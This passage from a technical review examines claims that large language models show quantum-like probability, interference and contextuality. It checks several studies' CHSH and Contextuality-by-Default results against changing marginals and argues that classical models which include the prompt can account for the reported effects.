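The preprint *Emergent Non-Classical Probabilistic Structure in Large Language Models Under Contextual Modulations* reports interference in tests of several language models on ambiguous judgements, belief revision, question order, conjunction fallacies and base rates. All the models violated the law of total probability, and the deviations depended on a phase and stayed within an upper bound. The preprint concludes that no single classical probability space can contain the answers.

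These findings alone give little support to quantum probability. Any deviation within the bound can be fitted by choosing a phase, so the form of the deviations is informative only if something fixes the phase in advance. A single probability space also cannot describe the data whenever a marginal changes between contexts, as in the invented bridge table, even without interference.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured violations of the law in seven recent models without assuming any particular explanation. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. From these records, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful works out at 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability is therefore

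0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for the overall probability and for every number on the left-hand side, each in a separate conversation, and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. Each model received the same 1,590 prompts. Some items stated all the necessary figures, and others used phrases such as "almost always correct". The items used invented names so that models could not answer from memory.

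The table gives the gaps in log-odds. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some items in three wordings and subtracted the variation between wordings, to separate lasting inconsistency from sensitivity to wording. The persistent gap is what remained. The shared lean is the average signed gap, which is positive if direct answers tended to be too high.

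| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a smaller set of items and gives more weight to large errors. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

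The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Such small gaps are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models inherently violate the law of total probability. The preprint may have found larger effects because it studied question order and other changes of context, whereas Potash asked each question in a separate conversation.

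The errors grew when models had to use judgement. Excluding longer chains of claims, every model's average gap was at most 0.055 on items with invented records and complete figures. On the hardest group, which combined verbal descriptions with compound claims, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Haiku's direct answers for compound claims tended to be too high, which is consistent with overestimating conjunctions, while Gemini's tended to be too low. The models' errors therefore can't be explained by one shared heuristic.

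A single phase for each model would not explain them either. Since √(pq) is never negative, the same phase would shift all of a model's direct answers in the same direction. Potash found that most of the persistent error varied from item to item, with only a small bias shared across items. A different phase for each item would fit much better, but it would be too flexible. For the textile plant, some phase fits any direct answer between about 0.13 and 0.49.

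Fitting a phase can also hide an ordinary mistake. In another item, technicians had charged batteries either slowly or quickly, and had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the better of two production lines. Potash asked for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. The correct answer was 0.605, and DeepSeek got every component right. But its direct answer was 0.6735, exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. DeepSeek had apparently ignored the difference between the production lines. An interference model could fit the same answer with a phase of about 83 degrees, but the fit would not reveal this mistake.

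More generally, the larger a model's gap, the larger the error in its direct answer tended to be, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some connection is inevitable, because two accurate answers cannot be far apart. Still, separate errors in estimating several probabilities seem enough to explain most of the inconsistency.

### Predicting answers with a phase fitted elsewhere

Basu (2026), in *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics*, proposes a fairer test for a planned experiment on navigation in virtual reality. The modeller estimates the phase in some environments, then uses that fixed value to predict the interference in others. The results support the quantum model only if it predicts the interference in the new environments better than classical models that include context and memory.

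Basu has no human results yet, but simulations suggest that such a test can work. The simulations compared a quantum model with five free parameters against a classical one with seven, on environments not used for fitting. When the quantum model generated the data, it performed better in 85% of simulated data sets with 240 observations per condition, and in 95% with 480. When the classical model generated the data, the quantum model never performed better.

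A similar test on GPT-5 could use the plane model, which has a single angle for each pair of states. A researcher would estimate the angle from "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" and use it to predict the other three conjunctions. The researcher would then compare these predictions with those of a classical joint distribution that has one parameter for how strongly the two states are linked.

Potash's items allow a test of interference itself. Gemini's direct answers were too low mainly on the compound claims with verbal descriptions, so a modeller could estimate one phase from half of those items and predict the other half. A classical model with the same number of parameters would lower the log-odds of every direct answer by a constant. The two models' predictions differ when items have the same total probability but divide it differently between their parts. For example, if one item's parts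 have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.25, another's have 0.49 and 0.01, and cos φ is −0.2, interference lowers the direct answer by 10 percentage points for the first item and 2.8 for the second. The classical shift lowers both by the same amount.

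## Do language models show contextuality beyond the direct effect of the prompt?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that they do. Several teams report that language models violate the CHSH inequality, which limits how strongly answers can be correlated if one joint distribution covers all of them. But a joint distribution also requires each question's marginal distribution to stay the same in every context, and in the best-documented experiment the marginals change enormously. Contextuality in the strict sense is the dependence on context that remains after allowing for those changes. Studies that allow for them report results ranging from no contextuality to contextuality in 71% of cases, largely because they build their joint distributions in very different ways.

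### Four questions in four pairs

Take four questions, A, A′, B and B′, each with one answer that scores +1 and one that scores −1. An experimenter asks them in four pairs, always one of the A questions with one of the B questions. For each pair, let E be the average product of the two scores. It is 1 if the scores always match, −1 if they never match, and 0 if they match half the time. The CHSH value combines the four averages:

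S = E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B).

The name comes from the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published the inequality in 1969, building on work by John Bell.

Suppose a respondent has a fixed answer to each of the four questions. For that respondent,

S = A′(B′ + B) + A(B′ − B).

If B and B′ have the same score, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they have different scores, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, S is 2 or −2. A joint distribution over all four questions describes a mixture of such respondents, so its S lies between −2 and 2.

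Quantum theory allows a larger S. For a suitably prepared pair of particles, E is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which two experimenters measure them. If the directions are 45 degrees apart in three of the four pairs of measurements and 135 degrees apart in the fourth, each pair contributes about 0.71 and S is about 2.83, the quantum maximum. The arithmetic maximum is 4, which requires three pairs whose results always match and one whose results never do.

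Physicists find these high values impressive because the marginals stay constant. The two measurements can take place far apart, and the choice of direction at one site does not change how often each result occurs at the other, a condition called no-signalling. If this condition fails, no single joint distribution can fit the results, whatever the value of S, for the same reason that none could fit the invented bridge table.

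### Whinnying horses and growling tigers

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2026) applied the inequality to the phrase "The Animal Acts" in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, where acting means making a sound. Question A offers horse or bear, A′ tiger or cat, B growls or whinnies, and B′ snorts or meows. Respondents answer an animal question and a sound question together by choosing which of four combinations, such as "The Horse Growls" or "The Bear Whinnies", is a good example of the phrase. Horse, tiger, growls and snorts score +1, and the other answers score −1.

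In an earlier experiment, 81 people had made these choices. Aerts and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking, and to an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a guided conversation, ChatGPT chose the whinnying horse, the snorting horse, the growling tiger and the meowing cat. These choices give an S of 4, and so did Gemini's. The researchers then collected 81 sets of answers from each model with each of two prompts. The exploratory prompt encouraged imagination and originality, and the neutral one asked only for a good example.

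| Average product of scores | 81 people | ChatGPT, exploratory | ChatGPT, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear, growls or whinnies | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| Horse or bear, snorts or meows | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Tiger or cat, growls or whinnies | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Tiger or cat, snorts or meows | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| S | 2.42 | 2.25 | 3.09 |

Gemini's S was 2.12 with the exploratory prompt and 4 with the neutral one.

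The human value is probably not due to chance. If the four choices are treated as independent, its standard error is about 0.17, so the value is well above 2. The two exploratory results are less certain, since neither would be two standard errors above 2 even if the 81 answers were independent. The answers were not independent, because each prompt asked for ten or eleven rounds in a single reply. Earlier rounds were therefore in the model's context, and an instruction to disregard them doesn't rule out their influence as a new conversation would.

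The neutral results are far above 2, but they have an ordinary explanation. A respondent who looks for the most natural combination will choose the tiger when growling is an option and the cat when meowing is. The choice of animal therefore depends on which sounds are available, which violates the no-signalling condition.

### Subtracting the change in the marginals

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala's theory, Contextuality-by-Default, separates this kind of direct influence from anything that remains. It treats the same question in two contexts as two random variables. In the bridge example, "safe" has a probability of 0.70 in one conversation and 0.50 in the other. However the two answers are paired, they must differ at least 20% of the time, but they need not differ more often. The data are contextual if no joint distribution can reproduce the observed pairs while keeping the disagreement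 between each question's answers in different contexts to this minimum.

For four pairs, Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, give the resulting test. Let Δ be the sum of the changes in the four questions' average scores. The data are contextual only if

S − 2 > Δ.

The general test puts a minus sign on one or three of the four averages, choosing the combination that gives the largest S. "The Animal Acts" already uses that combination. An average score is twice the probability of the +1 answer, minus 1, so the average changes by twice as much as the probability.

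The next table shows how often respondents chose each +1 answer in the two contexts where it was available.

| Answer | Context | 81 people | ChatGPT, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | with growls or whinnies | 68% | 53% |
| Horse | with snorts or meows | 62% | 84% |
| Tiger | with growls or whinnies | 86% | 78% |
| Tiger | with snorts or meows | 23% | 4% |
| Growls | with horse or bear | 31% | 54% |
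| Growls | with tiger or cat | 86% | 100% |
| Snorts | with horse or bear | 89% | 100% |
| Snorts | with tiger or cat | 25% | 4% |

For ChatGPT, the four probabilities change by 0.31, 0.74, 0.46 and 0.96. The sum of these changes is 2.47, and Δ is twice that, 4.94. S exceeds 2 by 1.09, which is less than Δ, so no contextuality remains. The same is true for the 81 people, with a Δ of 3.78 and an excess of 0.42, and for ChatGPT with the exploratory prompt, with a Δ of 3.75 and an excess of 0.25.

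The ChatGPT column corrects an apparent misprint in the published table, which lists 22% of the answers as "The Cat Whinnies". The reported S of 3.09 is possible only if those answers were "The Cat Growls". The printed figures would give an S of 3.53 and a Δ of 4.49, and the conclusion would be the same.

Aerts and colleagues do not give Gemini's percentages, but its S of 4 means that every choice between a tiger and a cat must have been a growling tiger or a whinnying cat in one pair, and a snorting tiger or a meowing cat in the other. If Gemini avoided whinnying cats and snorting tigers, its share of tigers fell from 100% in the first pair to zero in the second. That change alone adds 2 to Δ and cancels the whole excess.

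Since S cannot be more than 4, the excess cannot be more than 2. An experiment with a Δ of 2 or more therefore cannot show contextuality, however strong its correlations. In "The Animal Acts", Δ is at least 2 for both people and ChatGPT, so the corrected result gives no evidence that either shows contextuality and only weak evidence that either lacks it.

### Is the change itself the phenomenon?

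Aerts and colleagues would disagree that nothing of interest remains once the marginal changes are subtracted. They regard no-signalling as essential for detecting influences across physical distance, but distinguish physical location from the context of meaning. They use "entanglement" to mean that words behave differently in combination than in isolation, so the effect of "meows" on the choice between tiger and cat is part of what they set out to study. They also cite Itamar Pitowsky's proof that data with an S above 2 do not fit into a single classical probability space.

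The proof is correct, but calculating S is unnecessary because the changing marginals already rule out a single probability space. A table with an S of zero would also rule one out if the share of tigers fell from 78% to 4%. Adding the context as a variable, which is the conservative response, can handle both tables.

The changes also don't favour quantum theory in particular. If the animal and the sound are separate parts of a quantum system and each question measures one part, the marginals must stay constant, even when the parts are entangled. Aerts and Sozzo therefore allowed measurements that act on the whole combination, but a model with this freedom can fit any table. Four perpendicular lines in a four-dimensional space can represent the four possible answers to a pair of questions. Each pair can have its own set of lines, and for any four percentages, a modeller can rotate the lines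 until the state's projections match them.

Sienicki (2026) raised related objections to an early version of the paper. Bell's inference from such correlations assumes that the system's hidden state does not depend on which questions the experimenter asks. A language model's prompt contains the questions, so its internal state will normally depend on them. Sienicki also objected to describing an S of 4 as stronger entanglement, because entanglement in ordinary quantum theory can't raise S above 2.83. A value of 4 would have to be explained either by a theory that allows stronger correlations than quantum mechanics does, or by strong preferences for particular combinations. The second explanation seems much more plausible for combinations such as horses whinnying and cats meowing.

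Aerts and colleagues claim more broadly that people and language models have converged on the same way of organising meaning. They suggest that human thought evolved towards operations in a vector space, and that training leads language models to a similar structure much faster. Besides the CHSH values, they offer evidence from word frequencies. They rank the words of a story from most to least common and treat each word's rank as its energy level. The counts then follow the Bose-Einstein formula, which physicists use for certain indistinguishable particles, much more closely than the exponential formula for classical particles. In a 2,861-word Winnie-the-Pooh story written by Gemini, "it" appears 55 times. The Bose-Einstein formula gives 54 and the classical formula gives 22.

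Sienicki pointed out that, with rank in place of energy, the Bose-Einstein formula makes a word's frequency roughly proportional to 1/(rank + constant). This is close to the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, a familiar description of word frequencies unrelated to quantum theory. The exponential formula is a weak competitor because word counts fall much more slowly than it allows. In the published version, Aerts and colleagues reply that their formula explains deviations from a simple power law at both ends of the ranking. But they still plot it only against the exponential, so they omit the comparison that would support their claim. We would also expect models trained to imitate human writing to show a pattern similar to that of human writing.

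### Bell tests with separate conversations

A test closer to the physics experiments would ask the questions separately. Sienicki suggested giving them to isolated copies of a model, choosing the questions at random and repeating the trial many times. Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*. They gave models a sentence containing two ambiguous words and asked what each word meant. Four short descriptions, such as "You are a surgeon" and "You are a bus driver", served as the settings A, A′, B and B′. Another call to a model then sorted each interpretation into one of two common meanings.

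Their eight runs gave values of S from 1.2 to 2.8. The 2.8 came from only five trials, and the largest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. The researchers advised caution because changing marginals could produce values above 2.

In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 32 models and about 32,700 trials. They varied the word pair, the word order and the settings that control randomness, with ten trials for each combination. S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations (35.6%), including at least one for every model, and sometimes reached 4. They concluded that context helps to create meaning, and that no fixed assignment of meanings to a model's internal states could explain the answers. They did not correct for changes in the marginals.

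Agostino and colleagues' method should make an S above 2 impossible. Each trial uses four separate copies of a model, one for each setting, so it yields answers for A, A′, B and B′ together, and the list of trials is a joint distribution. By the earlier algebra, no single trial can have an S above 2, so the average cannot either, even when it is taken over the two ambiguous words. The higher values must come from some other feature of the calculation, which converts the products of the answers into a matrix borrowed from quantum theory before extracting the correlations. Agostino and colleagues do not explain how the calculation produces values above 2.

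If they had instead collected new answers for each pair of settings, ten trials per pair would have left a standard error of up to about 0.6 in S, so many results would exceed 2 by chance if the true value were slightly below it. The true value could not be above 2, because the copies share no memory and each answer depends only on that copy's prompt and its own random choices. Bell derived the limit from these conditions. On ordinary computers, an experiment can therefore produce a genuine excess only if the model sees both questions or something else connects the copies.

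### An apple, a strawberry and BERT

Lo and colleagues did correct for changes in the marginals, and they still found contextuality on an enormous scale. They used BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words. Their test uses sets of three sentences, which they introduce with "There is an apple and a strawberry":

1. One of them is red and the same one is round.
2. One of them is round and the same one is sweet.
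3. One of them is sweet and the other one is red.

Each sentence makes sense alone, but the three cannot all be true. The first two imply that the red fruit is also the sweet one, which the third contradicts.

The researchers replaced the first mention of the fruit in each sentence with a gap, as in "The [MASK] is red and the same one is round". They took BERT's probabilities for "apple" and "strawberry" and rescaled them to add up to 1. These probabilities are used only for the first answer, and the words "the same one" or "the other one" then determine the second, so the correlations are as strong as possible whatever BERT predicts. With three pairs, the maximum is 3 and the limit for a joint distribution is 1, so the excess is always 2 and the sentences count as contextual whenever Δ is below 2.

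Suppose BERT gives "apple" a probability of 80% in all three sentences. The apple is then red with probability 80% in the first sentence and 20% in the third, where the other fruit is the red one. The marginals for "round" and "sweet" do not change. The change of 0.6 in the probability of "red" makes Δ equal to 1.2, so the set is contextual. If the probability of "apple" were 99.9% each time, Δ would be 1.996 and the set would still be contextual. Any preference for one fruit passes the test if its probability is the same in all three sentences and below 100%.

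Lo and colleagues built 51,966,480 such sets from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia, and 71.1% of them (36,938,948) were contextual by this criterion. The distribution of Δ peaks sharply at 2, because BERT often gives the same noun a much higher probability than the other in all three sentences. Many sets must therefore have passed or failed by a tiny margin. In one example, with the nouns "series" and "sheep", Δ was 1.999.

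Lo and colleagues also used the sheaf approach, named after the mathematics of fitting local pieces of information into a whole. Its original form applies only when there is no signalling. Their version compares two numbers. The contextual fraction is the smallest share of the data that a non-contextual model must leave unexplained, and the signalling fraction is the smallest share that a model with constant marginals must leave unexplained. To count as contextual, a system of three pairs must have a contextual fraction more than six times its signalling fraction.

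The built-in contradiction always makes the contextual fraction 1, so the signalling fraction must be below one-sixth. This happens when BERT gives each noun a probability between about 42% and 58% in every sentence. Only 77,118 sets, or 0.148%, met this condition. The two totals differ by a factor of almost 500 for the same predictions because the smaller counts only near-ties, while the larger also includes strong preferences that stay the same across sentences.

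If a fair coin replaced BERT, every set would be contextual by both criteria, because the marginals would never change and the wording of the sentences would still create the contradiction. The study therefore measures BERT's uncertainty about a missing noun, and gives no evidence that BERT accepts the three sentences together. That uncertainty also explains why contextuality was more common when the nouns had similar meanings, if similar nouns are harder for BERT to choose between. Among the most similar 1% of noun pairs, the shares of contextual sets rose to 81.8% and 0.50%.

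The coin example also shows that a positive result implies little about quantum processes. A short classical computer program could toss a coin to answer one question, then give the same or the opposite answer to the other, depending on which pair it had received. It could reach an S of 4 with no change in the marginals, which is maximal contextuality and more than quantum theory allows. In a language model, a genuine positive result would mean that the choice of questions affects how the answers are correlated by more than can be seen in the marginals. That would be a discovery about how the model responds to its prompt, but it would not identify the mechanism.

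### A pronoun for somebody else

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports a more natural experiment, in which models chose a pronoun. One sentence read "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair", with "she" and "he" as the options. In some prompts, an earlier sentence used "his" or "her" for the customer. The customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's, so it should not affect the choice.

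The extra sentence, which contained an irrelevant pronoun, affected the choice in all five models, which had between 7 and 22 billion parameters. The models tended to repeat the gender they had just read. Without the extra sentence, the choices of four models correlated with human stereotypes about the roles. Nearly all of these correlations disappeared when the sentence was added, and in most models the irrelevant pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. These are direct influences, and the evidence for them is strong because each model gave at least 200 valid answers in each setting.

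Kumar and colleagues then applied Contextuality-by-Default to 180 pairs of sentences, using each sentence in a pair once as the opening and once as the target. The criterion for two questions in two orders is simpler than CHSH. A pair is contextual if reversing the order changes the average product of the scores by more than the sum of the changes in each question's average score. They report contextuality in 19% of the pairs for Qwen 2.5, 22% for Llama 3.1, 27% for GPT-OSS, 39% for Gemma 3 and 52% for Phi-4, and conclude that the models do more than repeat the earlier pronoun.

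The results depended heavily on which pronoun the prompt listed first. For GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine option came first, but only 3% were contextual when the feminine option came first. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. The overall percentages are higher than those for either order alone because they count a pair if it was contextual in either order. If the contextuality came from an irreducible link between the two people in the story, it should not largely disappear when the prompt lists "he" and "she" in the other order.

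There is a more basic problem with the joint distribution. The experimenters chose the first pronoun themselves and recorded only the second, so they never observed a pair of freely chosen answers. The formula in their paper fills the gap by multiplying the average scores of the two separate answers, which amounts to assuming that the answers are independent. Let these averages be x and y in one order and x′ and y′ in the other. The change in the product is

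xy − x′y′ = x(y − y′) + y′(x − x′).

Neither x nor y′ can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the change in the product can never exceed the combined change in the averages. The published formula therefore can never give a positive result. Kumar and colleagues must have calculated their percentages another way, and it is hard to say what the percentages mean without knowing how.

With this kind of prompt, an experimenter can obtain a sound joint distribution by also measuring the probabilities of the first answer, as Kang did to test the QQ equality. Kang certified none of those question pairs as contextual.

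According to the QQ equality, two answers disagree equally often in both question orders, so the average product of their scores is the same in both. By the criterion for two questions, any pair that satisfies the equality is therefore non-contextual, however large its order effect. The standard quantum model of order effects predicts no contextuality in pairs of yes-no questions, so finding it there would count against the model.

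### When zero is the only possible score

The most careful construction of joint distributions comes from *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Tuan, 2026), which audits business decisions. Tuan gave invented cases to two models, Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion), and asked whether an action was permitted, whether it was risky, whether someone should escalate it, and whether the evidence was complete. The four questions formed a cycle, and each prompt asked two neighbouring questions together. Each model answered four cases under two kinds of instruction, with 12 runs for every pair of questions.

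The corrected score was zero in all 16 combinations of model, case and instruction. In one insurance case, Gemma had an S of 3.83, close to the maximum of 4, but its Δ was 1.83, exactly the amount by which S exceeded 2. An earlier version of Tuan's analysis had made this case look strongly contextual because it mistakenly added up the changes in probability without doubling them, and so subtracted only half of the direct influence.

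This is weak evidence against contextuality because the answers varied so little. In 56 of the 64 sets of 12 runs, the model gave the same pair of answers every time. In the other eight, one of the two answers never changed. Tuan proves that one constant answer anywhere in the cycle makes a positive score impossible.

To see why, we can arrange the eight answers, two for each question, in a ring. Each answer sits between the answer the model gave alongside it and the answer to the same question in its other context. Starting anywhere, we can add the answers one at a time, making each fit the one before. This always works until the last answer must also fit the first, and contextuality is a failure at that final step. If the ring starts and ends at an answer that never changes, the last step automatically succeeds.

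The zeros were therefore unavoidable, given how often the models chose each answer. These 768 responses contain no contextuality, but they are very little evidence of what the models would do on less certain cases. Even for the same cases, 12 runs are too few to rule out an answer that never appeared, since an answer with a true probability of 10% has a 28% chance of being missed. The same proof applies to the neutral version of "The Animal Acts", in which ChatGPT always chose growling for the tiger or cat.

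A larger sample would help, but sampling takes a lot of computation. Tuan's score runs from 0 to 1, and in simulations the aim was to detect scores above 0.15. Even with 8,192 responses for every pair of questions, the measured score had to exceed about 0.38 to confirm such an effect, given deliberately cautious error margins. Reading the token probabilities directly, as Kang did, would avoid most of this computation, unless the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

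Finding suitable questions is harder. "The Animal Acts" contains one promising pair. Asked to choose between a horse and a bear, and between growling and whinnying, ChatGPT with the neutral prompt chose the whinnying horse 46% of the time and the growling bear 47%. The correlation was strong, and both marginals were close to one-half. A convincing test would need all four pairs to have these properties, and the preferred combinations would have to conflict, so that no fixed set of answers satisfied them all. Ordinary facts about animals and their sounds rarely conflict in this way. A better experiment would need questions for which the model itself produces the conflict, whereas Lo and colleagues had to write it into their sentences.

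## Would a classical model that includes the prompt do as well?

A classical model that treats the prompt as a variable can reproduce any answers a language model gives to a series of questions, so those answers can never prove that quantum probability is necessary. But the classical model that always fits is only a list of the observed frequencies and predicts nothing about a new prompt. Small quantum models and small classical models both make such predictions, but no study of language models appears to have compared the two on new answers.

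### One probability space for all the prompts

In the invented bridge example, the answer "safe" has a probability of 0.70 when the options read "yes or no" and 0.50 when they read "no or yes". No joint distribution over the answers alone can give both probabilities, but one that also includes the order of the options can. If the experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose the order, each combination of answers and order has half the probability it had in the earlier table.

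| Answers | Options read "yes or no" | Options read "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| A yes, B no | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| A no, B yes | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| A no, B no | 0.050 | 0.075 |

The eight probabilities add up to 1 and form an ordinary joint distribution. Dividing by the probability of each order recovers the original marginals: 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 and 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. A biased coin would also work, since its probability cancels in the division. The same construction works for any finite set of contexts. The modeller assigns the contexts positive weights that add up to 1, then multiplies each context's answer distribution by its weight.

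In *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, Dzhafarov and Kon (2017) find it awkward to treat the experimenter's choice of order as a random event. They would instead treat "safe, with 'yes' first" and "safe, with 'no' first" as two different random variables, which can have different distributions. In their view, changing the order of two questions is logically no different from asking them in another tone of voice.

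A language model running on ordinary hardware fits this description. The prompt determines the token probabilities, and a random number determines which token the program picks. For a one-word answer, the program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if it is below the probability of "yes" for that prompt. The same draw, say 0.6, could give "yes" with one order of the options and "no" with the other. The answer to every prompt is then a function of the same random number, so a single classical probability space covers them all. Rounding effects in the processor can be included as another variable.

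Even if a classical description always exists, it doesn't follow that calling two questions "incompatible" only gives the data a new name. Dzhafarov and Kon compare classical probability to logic and set theory, which make no empirical predictions and which no experiment can refute. Probability theory can be used to calculate the chance of an even number from the distribution of a die's results, but it does not determine that distribution. They regard quantum probability as a special-purpose theory that supplies distributions, which researchers then test in classical terms. The choice is therefore between particular theories of which answers a prompt will produce.

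Andrei Khrennikov objected that a single classical probability space may have to include events that nobody can observe, such as a particle passing through one particular slit while both are open. Dzhafarov and Kon (2018) replied that the basic description needs only the detector's reading and a list of which slits are open, both of which are observable. Khrennikov also pointed out that a quantum model specifies one state and one set of measurements, whereas many classical joint distributions can fit the same data. Dzhafarov and Kon answered that this uniqueness comes from extra assumptions, which experiments can refute. Having assumptions that can be tested this way is an advantage for a theory of behaviour.

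Reddiger (2026), in *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability*, makes a similar argument about Bell experiments. He constructs a classical model in which the detectors' random behaviour depends on their settings, and it violates the CHSH inequality by the maximum possible amount. Most physicists draw other conclusions from these experiments. When a language model reads both questions in one prompt, however, we should expect its answers to depend on both.

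### Answers that change the respondent

Psychologists usually compare quantum models with a narrower kind of classical model, which Sean Tull and Masanao Ozawa call Bayesian in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*. In a Bayesian model, a respondent has a hidden state that determines the probability of each answer, and answering leaves that state unchanged. Such a model is equivalent to a single joint distribution over answers, so it cannot produce an order effect or explain why asking one question changes the overall distribution of answers to another.

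In one experiment, participants saw faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When they made only this decision, they attacked 69% of the time. When they first had to say whether the face belonged to a good guy or a bad guy, they attacked 41% of those they called good and 63% of those they called bad, or 59% overall. No Bayesian model can produce these figures, because no weighted average of 41% and 63% can equal 69%.

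A classical model with three states can do as well. The respondent starts undecided, and categorising the face moves them to "good" with probability 0.17 or to "bad" with probability 0.83. The probability of attacking is 0.69 in the undecided state, 0.41 in "good" and 0.63 in "bad". A simple quantum model also fits these figures with a suitable phase, but no phase makes it fit the results for another set of faces. The three-state model would fit those results and any others.

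Tull and Ozawa prove that a similar recipe works for essentially any answers to successive questions. The states are the possible records of the questions and answers so far, and each record has its own probabilities for the next answer. The only condition is that earlier answers don't depend on later questions.

A chat model is very close to this construction, because each reply depends on a transcript of the earlier questions and answers. If the questions arrive in separate messages, the condition holds, because the model answers the first before it receives the second. The condition can fail if one prompt contains both questions, and the modeller then has to treat the whole prompt as the context.

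Order effects therefore rule out Bayesian models but not classical ones. Measuring a classical object can also change it. For example, a cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea. Bayesian models leave out this disturbance, and quantum theory is only one way to include it. Ozawa helped to introduce quantum instruments into psychology, yet he and Tull conclude that answers to successive questions can never make them necessary. Only questions answered in parallel could do so, if the answers violated a Bell inequality while the marginals stayed constant. Nobody has convincingly shown this in a language model.

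A classical model can even reproduce the QQ equality. Tull and Ozawa describe one from Ozawa's earlier work with Khrennikov, in which each respondent has an opinion on Clinton, an opinion on Gore, and one of three habits. After giving their first answer, some keep both opinions, some change their other opinion to match that answer, and the rest change it to the opposite. The model fits the Clinton-Gore poll with an error of 0.75%. In the model, respondents also repeat their first answer if asked the same question again later. The standard quantum model cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect.

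The QQ equality holds in this model because each respondent's two answers either match in both question orders or differ in both. The model can also fit every pair of tables that satisfies the equality. To see why, suppose everyone has one of the two habits that involve changing an opinion. With Clinton first, the people who say "yes" twice are the matchers who trust Clinton, and with Gore first, they are the matchers who trust Gore. These two shares can take any values up to the total share of matchers, and similar reasoning applies to the people whose answers differ. Surveys that confirm the equality therefore cannot favour the quantum model over this one.

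### What a table of frequencies cannot do

Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, accept that a modeller can always get a classical model to fit by letting its probabilities depend on the order of the questions. They object that such additions are made after the fact and are unlikely to carry over to related cases, whereas the axioms of a quantum model limit the modeller from the start. Tull and Ozawa largely agree. Their general recipe essentially copies all the data into the model, but they write that a quantum model that explained many decisions with very few parameters would be compelling evidence, even though classical models of the same decisions exist.

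However, data can violate real constraints. Pothos and Busemeyer reported that survey data satisfied reciprocity with surprising accuracy, but the reciprocity equations failed in most of the data sets that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues later tested.

Quantum models also involve arbitrary choices. Newell, van Ravenzwaaij and Donkin (2013) argue in *A quantum of truth?* that these models can suffer from the same arbitrariness that Pothos and Busemeyer criticise in others. In another commentary on Pothos and Busemeyer's article, Tentori and Crupi drew two plausible arrangements of the vectors for the Linda story, only one of which produces the conjunction fallacy. If both are plausible beforehand, quantum probability alone does not predict the fallacy.

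Lee and Vanpaemel object to using quantum theory at all. If the answer about Gore changes when the interviewer asks about Clinton first, they would add question order to the classical model as a factor F, replacing P(E | C) with P(E | C, F), and try to find out how it affects the answer. They argue that using quantum theory means assuming such an understanding is impossible, which discourages researchers from looking for it. Pothos and Busemeyer reply that classical models of cognition also leave individual answers to chance. They add that the relation between two subspaces explains order effects in a principled way, unlike an extra order parameter.

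The criticism is stronger for language models than for people, because the missing factor is often text that the experimenter wrote and can edit one word at a time. Huang used such edits to separate the effect of the word "no" from the effect of the last position. A quantum model with its own angle for each prompt could have reproduced the combined effect without showing that it had two causes. Researchers who use a quantum model can still look for causes, though, and a compact summary of behaviour can be useful even when they know the mechanism.

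### Counting parameters

To see how compact these models are, suppose an experimenter has n yes-no questions and asks every ordered pair of them in separate conversations. A free table needs n probabilities for the questions in first position. It also needs two for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, namely the probability of a "yes" to the second question after a "yes" to the first and after a "no". The total is

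n + 2n(n − 1) = n(2n − 1).

The repetition model also needs the n first-position probabilities, plus either one repetition rate for all the questions or a separate rate for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

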